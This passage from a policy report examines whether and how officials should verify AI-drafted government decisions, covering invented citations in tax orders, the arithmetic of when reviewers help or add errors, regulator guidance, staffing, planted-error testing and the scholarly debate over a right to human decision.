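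Surveys are more encouraging, but they can't show whether people's checks find mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. People may, however, remember the few answers they checked and forget the many they didn't.

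Reviewers can confirm that a cited case exists and still miss an error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest failure, because an authority must also support the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of the proceedings. For example, a draft might cite a genuine 2015 judgment that allowed a tax office to extend a deadline, even though the legislature has since changed the deadline. A clerk who looked up the case would find that it exists and is quoted accurately, and would catch the error only by knowing about the change or checking for one.

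Errors of this kind occur even in specialist software. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17–33% in commercial legal research tools that search a collection of legal texts before answering. Newer tools may well do better, but the tests show that a tool with access to real sources can still give an incorrect account of them.

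Legal reasoning takes longer to check than a citation. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (November 2025) reports how language models did on the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included a written judgment. Board members and judges marked the results. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The markers said the writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" and worried that it could mislead less experienced lawyers.

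Those models are now a year out of date, and current ones would probably do better. But the markers found serious errors because they were experienced and their job was to look for them, and that matters whichever model is used. The probationary tax officer in Gujarat was neither experienced nor assigned to look for errors. The researchers also had another language model mark the exam, and its marks differed substantially from the humans', so an agency can't assume that a second AI will catch what a busy officer misses.

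Omissions are even harder to catch. An officer can check a stated wage against the payslip that the draft refers to, but nothing in a draft points to what it leaves out, as with the missing letter in the land dispute. Checking citations takes longer as the draft gets longer, but finding an omission means going through the whole file, however short the draft is.

### When does review make decisions worse?

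Reviewers can fix errors, but they can also introduce new ones by overriding correct outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop a benefit, simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger.

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. The errors that reviewers miss come to *e*(1 − *d*), and the ones they add come to (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore:

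*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose that reviewers correct 40% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. These figures are only illustrative. In 1,000 decisions, the results would be:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 (13.6%) |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 (4.9%) |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 (2.6%) |

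The same reviewers greatly reduce the errors of a poor system, make almost no difference to a fairly good one and more than double the errors of a very good one. Their competence is the same in every row, but a better system leaves them fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs that they can wrongly change.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the errors it fixes, *ed*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. This happens when *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). With the figures above, the break-even value of *e* is 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%.

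The caseworkers in Los Angeles had a much higher break-even point. On the 35 difficult questions, they reached the right answer 18.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and departed from a correct suggestion 27% of the time. If those rates held, their review would improve accuracy only if the chatbot got more than about 59% of these questions wrong. (The questions were multiple choice, so *d* here excludes cases in which a caseworker replaced one wrong answer with another.) They would presumably have done better on both measures with a manual to consult.

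Looking up citations is worthwhile even when few are invented, because a genuine judgment will rarely seem false when checked against a database. If a clerk catches 95% of invented cases and wrongly rejects one genuine case in 1,000, the check prevents more errors than it causes as long as more than about 0.1% of the citations are invented. It therefore makes sense to have people verify citations even if AI tools become very accurate. There is a weaker case for having them reconsider every risk score, because the more accurate the scores are, the more chances reviewers have to change a correct one.

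The formula treats *d* as fixed, which probably overstates how many errors reviewers correct. If reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer, they will correct less than 40% of the errors in a system that is wrong only 1% of the time. They may also override the system less often and so add fewer errors, which makes the overall effect hard to predict.

The arithmetic also leaves out how much harm each error does. Wrongly stopping a disabled person's benefit is usually much worse than paying someone an extra week by mistake. If each error that reviewers fix does five times as much harm as each one they add, the break-even point falls from 4.8% to about 1%. A welfare office could then reasonably keep a check that slightly increased the number of mistakes, because the remaining mistakes would be less harmful.

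An agency would need to know *d* and *f* to do this calculation itself, and its ordinary records are unlikely to contain them. For example, Michigan's review of its fraud findings could not show how many of the computer's errors investigators had already corrected.

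## What would an effective verification rule contain?

If a rule requires only that a human verify AI output, an official can comply by signing whatever the software produces. A better rule would specify which decisions need a check, what the official must examine and record, and how the agency will find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Most of the necessary clauses already exist in some court order, directive or regulator's advice, but no single rule yet contains them all.

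Two European regulators have given the most practical advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why human review often fails, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the EDPS's recommendations into a self-assessment form. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addressed similar issues in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version, published in July 2025, also calls for manageable workloads and genuine authority to override.

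### Which decisions need a check?

A clause on scope could read:

> *An official must verify any AI output that the agency relies on to refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim a payment, or to impose a tax, penalty or other burden. The agency may grant a request in full without this check.*

Under this wording, the rule applies based on what happens to the person, whether the software is a risk score, a chatbot or a spreadsheet. Like Canada's directive, it covers tools that only assist an official. It also covers a chatbot that an officer uses without telling anyone.

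India's tax refunds are a good test of the exemption for approvals. A firm that exports goods can claim back the GST it has paid on its materials. *GST moving to 'trust first, verify later' regime* (IANS, 2026) reports that the chairman of the central tax board said in November 2026 that nearly 90% of low-risk refund claims now go through automatically. PIB, the Indian government's press office, also gives a figure of 90%, but for the share of the money in each low-risk claim that is refunded provisionally. One figure may be a garbled version of the other, but the case for an exemption is the same either way.

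As with Canada's visitor visas, a mistaken approval does not harm the applicant, and the firm gets its money within three working days, according to Free Press Journal's *Automatic GST Refund Excludes Disputed Claims, Finance Ministry Clarifies*. The government bears the cost of mistakes. To limit them, it excludes firms with a pending dispute over an earlier refund, and an officer may skip the provisional payment and examine a claim in full, as ClearTax's *56th GST Council Meeting Highlights* explains. The government should still check a random sample of the automatic payments, because a fake exporter who learns which claims the software rates as low risk could collect the money and disappear.

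The exemption should cover only firms that the software rates as low risk. The others have to wait, and a small exporter may need the refund to pay its suppliers. The Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered a similar situation in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter to the country's tax administration. In its view, some extra effort or an ordinary manual check does not normally affect a taxpayer significantly, but it does if the software picks out the same people year after year, for example chronically ill people with low incomes who deduct high medical costs. An agency therefore needs to check whom its software repeatedly sends for review, even if a person decides each case properly.

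Refusals and penalties are different because a mistake harms the person affected. The same administrative step may need human verification in some cases but not others. In October 2026 India's GST Council, which brings together the central and state governments, proposed that software should accept a firm's own request to cancel its tax registration once the firm has filed its returns and paid what it owes (IANS's *57th GST Council addresses concerns across registration, returns, refunds, input tax credit* (2026)). Nobody needs to verify that kind of cancellation, but when an officer cancels a registration against the firm's will, as happened to Faiz Enterprise in Gujarat, someone needs to verify the decision.

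An agency could evade the clause by returning a claim as incomplete or leaving it in a queue, without ever formally refusing it. The rule should therefore treat a claim as refused once the legal deadline has passed, and treat a 70% refund as a refusal of the other 30%.

The rule should also bar some systems from use. The EDPS advises that an agency should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly, because reviewers cannot make up for a faulty design. This prevents an agency from buying a poor tool and relying on its staff to correct the errors. The weakness is that an agency may measure "frequent" by counting overrides, and a poor tool will have few overrides if its reviewers are inattentive.

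### What must the official check?

The clause on content has to describe actions that someone else can later confirm:

> *The official must open every cited authority in an official source and confirm that it supports the point, compare every stated fact with the file, look for relevant material that the draft omits, and write reasons that he or she can defend without the draft.*

Gujarat's instructions already require the steps that concern case law. Singh (2026), a former secretary to the Indian government, proposes in *When AI enters courtroom, justice must remain human* that every citation found with AI should carry a trail of the case number, court, date, source and, where there is one, the neutral citation (a reference that does not depend on any publisher). This trail would have exposed the invented judgments in all the Indian cases, because nobody can supply an official source for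 a judgment that does not exist.

Suppose a tax officer uses a language model to draft an order against a furniture maker. All the details, including the tax rules, are invented. According to the draft, transport records show sales of 2.1 million rupees in March, but the firm declared only 1.2 million. The draft cites three judgments, calls the gap of 900,000 rupees deliberate, and demands 18% of it in tax (162,000 rupees) plus an equal penalty.

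Before opening the draft, the officer spends twenty minutes reading the notice, the firm's reply and the records. In its reply, the firm explains that customers returned furniture worth 400,000 rupees, and it attaches the credit notes. The officer writes down a provisional view that the gap is smaller than the notice alleged and that there is little evidence of intent.

The officer then opens the draft and looks up the judgments, which takes ten minutes. The first supports the use of transport records when a firm cannot explain a difference. The second does not exist, and the third is real but concerns late tax returns. Checking the figures takes another fifteen minutes. The transport records do add up to 2.1 million rupees, but they include a delivery worth 300,000 that the firm cancelled the same day. Without that delivery and the returned furniture, the unexplained gap is 200,000 rupees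 and the tax on it is 36,000.

Nothing in the file suggests that the firm hid these sales on purpose. The officer therefore spends the last quarter of an hour writing reasons for a lower penalty, which this imaginary law sets at 10% of the tax for careless mistakes. The firm now owes 39,600 rupees instead of 324,000. The officer leaves this record on the file:

| Item in the AI draft | What the officer opened | What the officer found | What the officer did |
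|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Official database (case number, court, date and paragraph noted) | It supports the use of transport records | Kept it and copied the paragraph |
| Second judgment | Official database, by name and by number | No such judgment | Removed it and reported the fault |
| Third judgment | Official database | It concerns late returns | Removed it |
| Sales of 2.1 million rupees | Transport records | 300,000 rupees came from a cancelled delivery | Corrected the figure |
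| No mention of returned goods | The firm's reply and credit notes | Customers returned goods worth 400,000 rupees | Added them and recalculated the tax |
| Deliberate evasion | The whole file | No evidence of intent | Cut the penalty to 3,600 rupees |

The fake judgment is the most embarrassing mistake in this draft, but the returned furniture made the largest difference to the tax. The officer knew about the furniture only from reading the reply. An officer who checked only the citations would have removed two judgments and still sent the firm a demand for 324,000 rupees.

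The obvious way for an officer to cheat is to have the language model fill in the record too, which would look much the same as a genuine one. A log from the law database would show whether the officer had opened the judgments, though not whether the officer had read them. A colleague who repeats the checks for a few entries in a sample of records would catch most made-up entries. The requirement to defend the reasons also helps if somebody enforces it, for instance by asking the officer at an appeal hearing why the penalty is 10% and not 100%.

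Without such records, an agency may be unable to prove that its staff check anything. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and taxpayers for closer attention. It told the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that people intervened in the use of more than three-quarters of these tools and that nobody intervened for almost 15%. The regulator replied that it also had to be established whether the intervention was meaningful. In a published response, the Belastingdienst said one of the regulator's serious concerns was that meaningful intervention was sometimes missing, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to show that it took place.

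### What does the reviewer need?

**Authority.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers could override the result but rarely did. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides, according to EDPS. During a pilot, a trainer had warned advisers not to correct the results because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves, according to Polish research cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

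A rule could forbid managers to punish overrides made in good faith, but managers could still discourage overrides in subtler ways, such as through paperwork. The EDPS wants agencies to record and analyse every override, which is useful for finding faults in the system. But if an override takes a page of explanation and an approval takes one click, a tired officer will approve the output. The rule should require equally detailed written reasons for both.

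Reviewers also need a way to deal with faults that affect more than one case. The EDPS recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets reviewers halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. A Robodebt caseworker who realised that an annual average could not prove a fortnightly debt could have used this power. A manager could undo the halt by quickly restarting the system, so a restart should require written reasons from someone senior.

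**Training** should include examples of the system's own failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw failures during training showed less automation bias. A tax office could give new officers ten old AI drafts, four of them faulty, and ask them to find the faults. An agency could evade this clause with an online course and a quiz, which would show that staff know what automation bias is but not that they can resist it.

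**Time** for review needs a specific figure, or the agency will allow too little. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a ban on combining review with other tasks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no standard time because the right amount depends on the decision. An agency can follow both by timing experienced staff on a few dozen cases of each kind and using the results to set the maximum workload. It must then drop any target that would push staff to exceed it. EDPS reports that Robodebt's performance targets put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and that many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly.

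**Access to the evidence** means access to the original documents as well as the data that the software used. The Dutch draft gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the manager can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If the appointment is in a calendar on another system that the manager cannot open, the check will fail however conscientious the manager is.

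An effective rule would have reviewers form their own view before they see the algorithm's output. People tend to hold on to the first figure or label they see, which is called anchoring. A caseworker who first sees a claimant's name next to a red fraud score will read the file differently from one who first sees the claimant's payslips. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having reviewers make some decisions before the algorithm does and comparing the results. According to the EDPS, some radiologists already make a first judgment before they see the software's findings.

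Both regulators propose this mainly as a way to test reviewers or as an option to consider. Making it routine for penalties and refusals would be worthwhile, with software that keeps the draft locked until the official has entered a provisional view. But forming that view first uses up much of the time that AI was supposed to save. The officer in the furniture case still avoided writing a first draft but had to read the file. Some officials will also enter "no view yet" every time, which is easy to spot in the records but hard to prevent.

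### How many people would it take?

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year and spends ten minutes checking each one. The checks would take about 16,700 hours. If an official works 1,650 hours a year (220 days of seven and a half hours), the agency needs about ten full-time reviewers, each checking 45 cases a day.

Ten minutes would have been enough to look up the three judgments in the furniture case but not to read the firm's reply. Giving every case a full hour would take 61 officials, which few agencies could afford. The exemption for approvals offers a way out. If 15,000 of the 100,000 cases end in a refusal or a penalty, the same ten people can give each of those an hour and still have time to test the system:

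| Task | Cases a year | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify refusals and penalties | 15,000 | 60 | 15,000 |
| Review a sample of them a second time | 600 | 60 | 600 |
| Check a sample of the automatic approvals | 1,700 | 30 | 850 |
| Review cases with planted errors | 200 | 60 | 200 |
| **Total** | | | **16,650** |

If 30% of decisions were unfavourable instead of 15%, the agency would need nearly twice as many people. The table leaves out time for training, meetings and hearings, so a real agency would need more than ten officials even at 15%.

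A second reviewer for every case would be the most expensive addition. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects. This would cover all 15,000 refusals and penalties and require about nine more officials. An agency with a limited budget could reserve second reviews for its largest penalties. The two reviewers should work separately, because the second will be tempted to agree if the first has already signed.

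### Do the reviewers find anything?

Managers often look first at the override rate, since the software records it anyway. On its own, a low rate proves nothing. In each of the three offices below, reviewers handle 1,000 cases and override the system 20 times:

| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides that fix an error | Overrides that create an error | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
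| Good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good system, careless reviewers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

All three offices would report an override rate of 2%. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. As with the 98% agreement in the imaginary welfare office, nobody can tell from that figure whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by making trivial changes.

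To learn more, the agency needs cases in which it already knows the answer. In a well-established airport security method, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The Dutch regulator proposes a similar method called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading data or outputs and checks whether they object.

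To test its reviewers, a tax office could plant four kinds of error in its drafts: an invented judgment, a real judgment that does not support the point, a wrong total, and an argument from the taxpayer that the draft ignores. It should report the results for each kind separately, since reviewers who catch every invented judgment may miss most omissions. It also has to withdraw each planted case before an order goes out. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they do not harm individuals or interfere with the reviewers' work.

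A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower. If they catch 160 of 200, the margin shrinks to about 6 points. At an hour a case, the larger test takes 200 hours, a small part of the 16,650 hours in the staffing table.

Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers catch but not how many they add by overriding correct outputs. To measure the added mistakes, a second official has to decide a sample of real cases blind, as in the welfare office example, and a third can settle any disagreement. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and advises including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The sample also gives an estimate of the system's error rate. With those three figures, the agency can work out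 whether review prevents more errors than it causes.

Sampling finds mistakes only after the agency has sent the order, and it does not help people whose cases are outside the sample. The EDPS therefore suggests more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. If the sample shows that the software keeps making the same mistake, the agency should also check earlier cases for it.

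Agencies benefit from good results, so they may plant only easy errors, warn staff that a test is coming, or test only new staff. An outside auditor should choose the errors and the dates, and include people who have used the system for a long time, as Spatola recommends. The agency must also be careful how it uses the results. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, and ranking individual officers would probably have that effect.

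### Who answers for a mistake?

The clauses so far mostly concern what happens inside the agency. The person who receives the order needs some protection too, and officials need a reason to comply:

| Clause | Misuse it prevents | Who already uses or recommends it | How an agency could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the person what the AI did and what the official checked | Nobody can contest an AI output they don't know about | Colombia's judicial guidelines; Singh, for documents that lawyers file | Put "AI may have assisted" on every letter |
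| Let a different official hear any challenge, and collect no money until then | The agency takes the money before anyone has listened | EDPS, for accessible appeals; Michigan's 2017 settlement, for the delay | Set a short deadline, or give the second official only the first one's order |
| Keep case files out of public chatbots, and supply a secure tool | An officer hands a taxpayer's records to an outside company | Singh; Colombia's guidelines, which tell staff to avoid free chatbots | Ban public chatbots but supply nothing, so that staff use their own phones |
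| Set aside orders that nobody verified, and discipline anyone who falsifies the record | Skipping the check costs the agency nothing | India's courts, for orders with fake precedents | Withdraw the order quietly when someone complains, and leave similar orders in force |

The best disclosure would be the verification record itself. If the furniture maker received it with the order, the firm could see that the officer had counted the credit notes and could point out anything still missing. A firm that sees the corrections has more reason to trust the result, though officials may dislike showing taxpayers how bad the first draft was.

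Deleting names doesn't always protect confidentiality. An officer might delete the firm's name before pasting its accounts into a public chatbot, but if the firm is the only piano maker in the district, its products will identify it. Singh would like India to build secure systems for courts and lawyers that draw on authenticated databases and indicate clearly when they contain no authority on a point. A tax department could use the same kind of tool, which would give officers less reason to use a public one.

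Sanctions can easily fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a person may absorb the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by the EDPS). Air crash investigations have long had the same problem, because a finding of pilot error can hide poor training, confusing controls or pressure from the airline.

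In the Faiz Enterprise case, the tax officer deserved some of the blame, since he could have looked up the invented judgment in minutes. But the department had let him, a probationer, issue an order that could close a business, and its own appeal authority had upheld the order. A rule that punished only the officer would leave the next probationer in the same position.

The remedy is to give duties to the people who control reviewers' working conditions. A senior manager should have to approve the workload quota, confirm each year that the agency has enough reviewers to meet it, and publish the results of the planted-error tests. After a serious failure, the agency should investigate the causes, as EDPS recommends, including why its procedures let the mistake through. If an officer with 90 cases a day missed a fake judgment, the manager who set the quota should answer for it, but an officer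 who had enough time and invented the verification record should answer for the failure personally. Singh makes a similar point about law firms, where a senior lawyer remains accountable for a junior's draft.

Managers could evade this by setting a reasonable official quota and praising whoever exceeds it. The software's timestamps would show the real pace, so the outside auditor should have access to them.

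Vendors should have duties too, because an agency cannot test or repair a system it does not understand. The contract should require the vendor to disclose known error rates, link each statement in a draft to its source, hand over the logs, report faults it learns about from other customers, and allow independent tests. Some organisations told the Dutch regulator they doubted they could impose requirements on outside developers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. A small town probably can't impose them alone, but it could buy jointly with others. A national tax authority has more bargaining power, and Nevada wrote an accuracy requirement into its contract with Google.

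If a vendor knew that its tool tended to leave out taxpayers' arguments and did not tell the agency, the contract should make the vendor pay to correct the resulting orders. Vendors usually defend themselves by describing the product as an assistant and leaving all responsibility for checking to the customer. That defence is reasonable for a mistake that a competent reviewer would catch with the time and information available, but not for a known flaw that the vendor did not disclose.

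## Should human verification be mandatory, and who should impose it?

Proper checks take a lot of staff time, and the evidence that they improve decisions is mixed. Some legal scholars would rather have governments improve the software. Others think a person should take responsibility for a decision even if the software makes fewer mistakes than officials do. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many errors reviewers catch, and partly about what a government owes the people it has power over.

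### Someone must answer for the decision

A statute gives tax officers the power to impose penalties. A firm that receives a penalty can demand reasons, a court can order the officer to appear, and the department can discipline an officer who acts badly. None of this can happen to a language model. If the officer signs a model's draft without reading it, the firm can still complain about the officer, but the officer knows no more than the firm does about why the penalty is so high.

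In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept that a reviewer with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision may legitimately bear responsibility for it. A reviewer without these may be only a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for others, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. A verification mandate makes matters worse if it creates jobs of this kind.

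Accountability does not always require a check of each case. Australian social security law treats a computer's benefit decisions as the department head's own, although the department head has seen almost none of them. This arrangement may be enough for a pension that depends on a date of birth, because if the program uses the wrong age limit, the department head can answer for the mistake and correct it for everyone. It is not enough when the decision depends on whether a particular firm meant to evade tax, because nobody can properly answer for that judgment without having made it.

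In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India gave a longer-term reason for keeping people involved. It warned that people find delegation comfortable, and that those who habitually delegate their thinking may lose the ability to tell right from wrong. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes a more modest worry. People develop legal judgment by making real decisions, so if they leave the decisions to AI, they may lose the skill they need to criticise its work. This is a good reason to keep officials in practice, but an agency could do that by having them decide some cases without AI, rather than by verifying every output.

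### Judgment about one person's case

Suppose a welfare office may accept a late claim if the claimant had "good cause". A woman applies six weeks late because she was nursing a brother who then died. A predictive tool could report how often officers accepted claims that were six weeks late, but somebody still has to decide whether her reason is good enough.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the decision. In the late claim, the software might measure the length of the delay instead of assessing the reason for it.

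The usual objection is that officials' judgments vary too much. Tasioulas cites an American study of asylum applications randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such unwanted variation "noise", and points out that an algorithm gives the same answer from one day to the next. Binns recognises a related problem, that some people may get more human judgment than others. American judges, for example, have been more willing to override risk scores in favour of white defendants.

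Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule is not noise if there is a good reason for it and the official reliably recognises such reasons. The child protection teams that used a risk score seem to have recognised them fairly well, but most of the bail judges did not. Individual justice therefore supports a mandate mainly where the law requires a judgment and officials know something relevant that the software does not. It gives little support for requiring someone to recheck a flat-rate payment.

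### Reasons that an official actually holds

Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes without explaining anything and hurries to the next patient. The other treats free people, discusses the illness with them and prescribes nothing until they agree. Plato's speakers prefer the second doctor, and their preference doesn't seem to depend only on which doctor cures more patients.

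Eugene Volokh, an American law professor whose work Tasioulas discusses, takes the opposite view of judging, with the motto "consider the output, not the method". Volokh would in principle accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its written judgments as persuasive as those of human judges.

Tasioulas objects that a program's decisions can match the law even if the law did not guide the program. On this view, the main purpose of the rule of law is to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. Tasioulas asks whether a decision-maker that lacks this capacity can fully respect it in others.

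The argument concerns AI that replaces appeal judges, so it applies only partly to an officer who works from an AI draft. But it helps explain what is wrong with signing a draft unread. Suppose the draft order against the furniture maker says the evasion was deliberate because the gap in the sales figures was so large. If the officer never considered that reasoning, nobody in the department holds the view the firm is trying to rebut, so even an excellent reply would have no one to persuade.

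Tasioulas accepts that such concerns alone would not settle whether to allow automation. Most people would prefer a correct refund with no explanation to a thoughtful but wrong refusal. An official's own reasons matter most to someone who faces a penalty or has lost an income, and who may want to dispute the decision.

### A right to accurate software instead

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider effects on society. Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The tool must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet the usual standards of its industry and respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics,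 which means that out of every 100 people given a 20% risk, about 20 have the predicted outcome.

Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to support giving everyone a human review, but Huq answers that people whom the software rightly refused will ask for reviews too, and some will talk a reviewer into a wrong decision. People with money and education may be more likely to appeal than people with good grounds. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same point with exam results. If mostly wealthy parents challenge low marks that were correct, reviews could add more errors than they remove.

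This is a serious objection to the British approach, in which a person reviews a case only on request. It is weaker against verifying every refusal, because which cases get attention then doesn't depend on who is most confident or has the best lawyer. The risk that a reviewer believes a false story also depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A clerk who compares dates of birth to check whether a record belongs to Taylor or someone else will seldom get it wrong.

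Taylor would also gain little from a right to good calibration, because evidence that a tool performs well on average would not have helped her get her own refusal reversed. A tool could be right about 99% of 100,000 applicants and still wrongly refuse as many as 1,000 of them.

Huq limits the proposal to high-volume decisions for which there is enough past data to make good predictions, and excludes those that need an ethical judgment. The article also predates officials' use of chatbots to draft orders. Measuring calibration would not detect an invented precedent in a single order, but an officer who looked the case up would. So one can accept most of Huq's argument about risk scores and still require officers to verify citations.

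### Comparing software with real officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that governments should ask whether a digital system would work better than the existing human one, not whether it would be perfect. They describe official procedures as "human algorithms" with faults of their own. They want governments to decide case by case, considering whether the task suits machine learning and whether the system would bring demonstrable improvements. They also argue in a shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), that officials need not guarantee perfection before they automate.

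This is a fair test, but people who defend human review often fail to apply it. If officials wrongly refuse 8% of claims and software wrongly refuses 5%, rejecting the software because of that 5% leaves more people without money they are owed. Review can also harm claimants by slowing decisions, an irony Daly points out in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*.

But the test can be too easy to pass. Michigan's investigators and its computer both made fraud findings from averaged wages, so a new system could have outperformed both and still accused people unlawfully. Someone also has to measure the improvement on cases whose right answers are known, and the agency that wants to buy the system is not the best one to do it. If a government took the word "demonstrable" seriously, agencies would not have to check every output, but they would have to prove that leaving some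 unchecked does no harm.

### Green's alternative: evidence first, then public approval

Green argues that human oversight rules can make things worse by giving governments an excuse to use systems they should not use. Austria's public employment service, for example, promotes its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people complain about its limits, the service calls it a mere "second opinion" that a person reviews. In Detroit, the police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

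Green would move the scrutiny to an earlier point. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to write a public report justifying the plan. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the role of the software would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

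| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people; software only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people; software only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing this with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan how to monitor those officials afterwards, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

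The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must already publish a report on surveillance technology and discuss it at an open meeting before getting the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

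This would probably have helped with Robodebt, because welfare lawyers could have objected to income averaging before the first letter went out. It also puts responsibility on the people who choose the system.

Green's process would have done much less to stop the probationary tax officer in Gujarat, because a procedure for approving new systems does not catch an officer who decides on his own to use a chatbot. Public approval also has limits, since a council may approve whatever the police request, and few people comment on the software used in a benefits office. The process is better suited to stopping bad systems than to finding errors in individual drafts, so an agency that lets staff draft with AI would still need someone to check them.

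### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues object to laws that add a person to automated decisions without saying why. They don't take a side on whether people or machines should decide. In their view, policymakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The policymaker sees a weakness in the software, adds a person who is supposed to lack it, and overlooks the new problems that arise when the two work together.

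They describe nine reasons for including a person:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
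| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

The powers a human reviewer needs depend on the reviewer's role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them but, according to Crootof and colleagues, does not need the power to change them. If a law requires only human involvement, an agency can hire people to explain refusals and tell the legislature that they are there to correct errors.

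American railway rules show how exact a law can be. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must allow for the operator's limited memory and attention, keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, and explain the system's automatic actions to the operator. Railway companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can test them later. A welfare agency could do the same by recording that it expects reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors, then publishing how many they caught. Crootof and colleagues caution that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify where lives are not at risk.

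It is also fairer to blame a reviewer whose role is clear. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that British and EU law focuses on certain arrangements for human review that may not achieve their aims, and that failures are often beyond the reviewer's control. It recommends that the law consider this when assigning responsibility, to avoid scapegoating reviewers.

### Do better models weaken the case?

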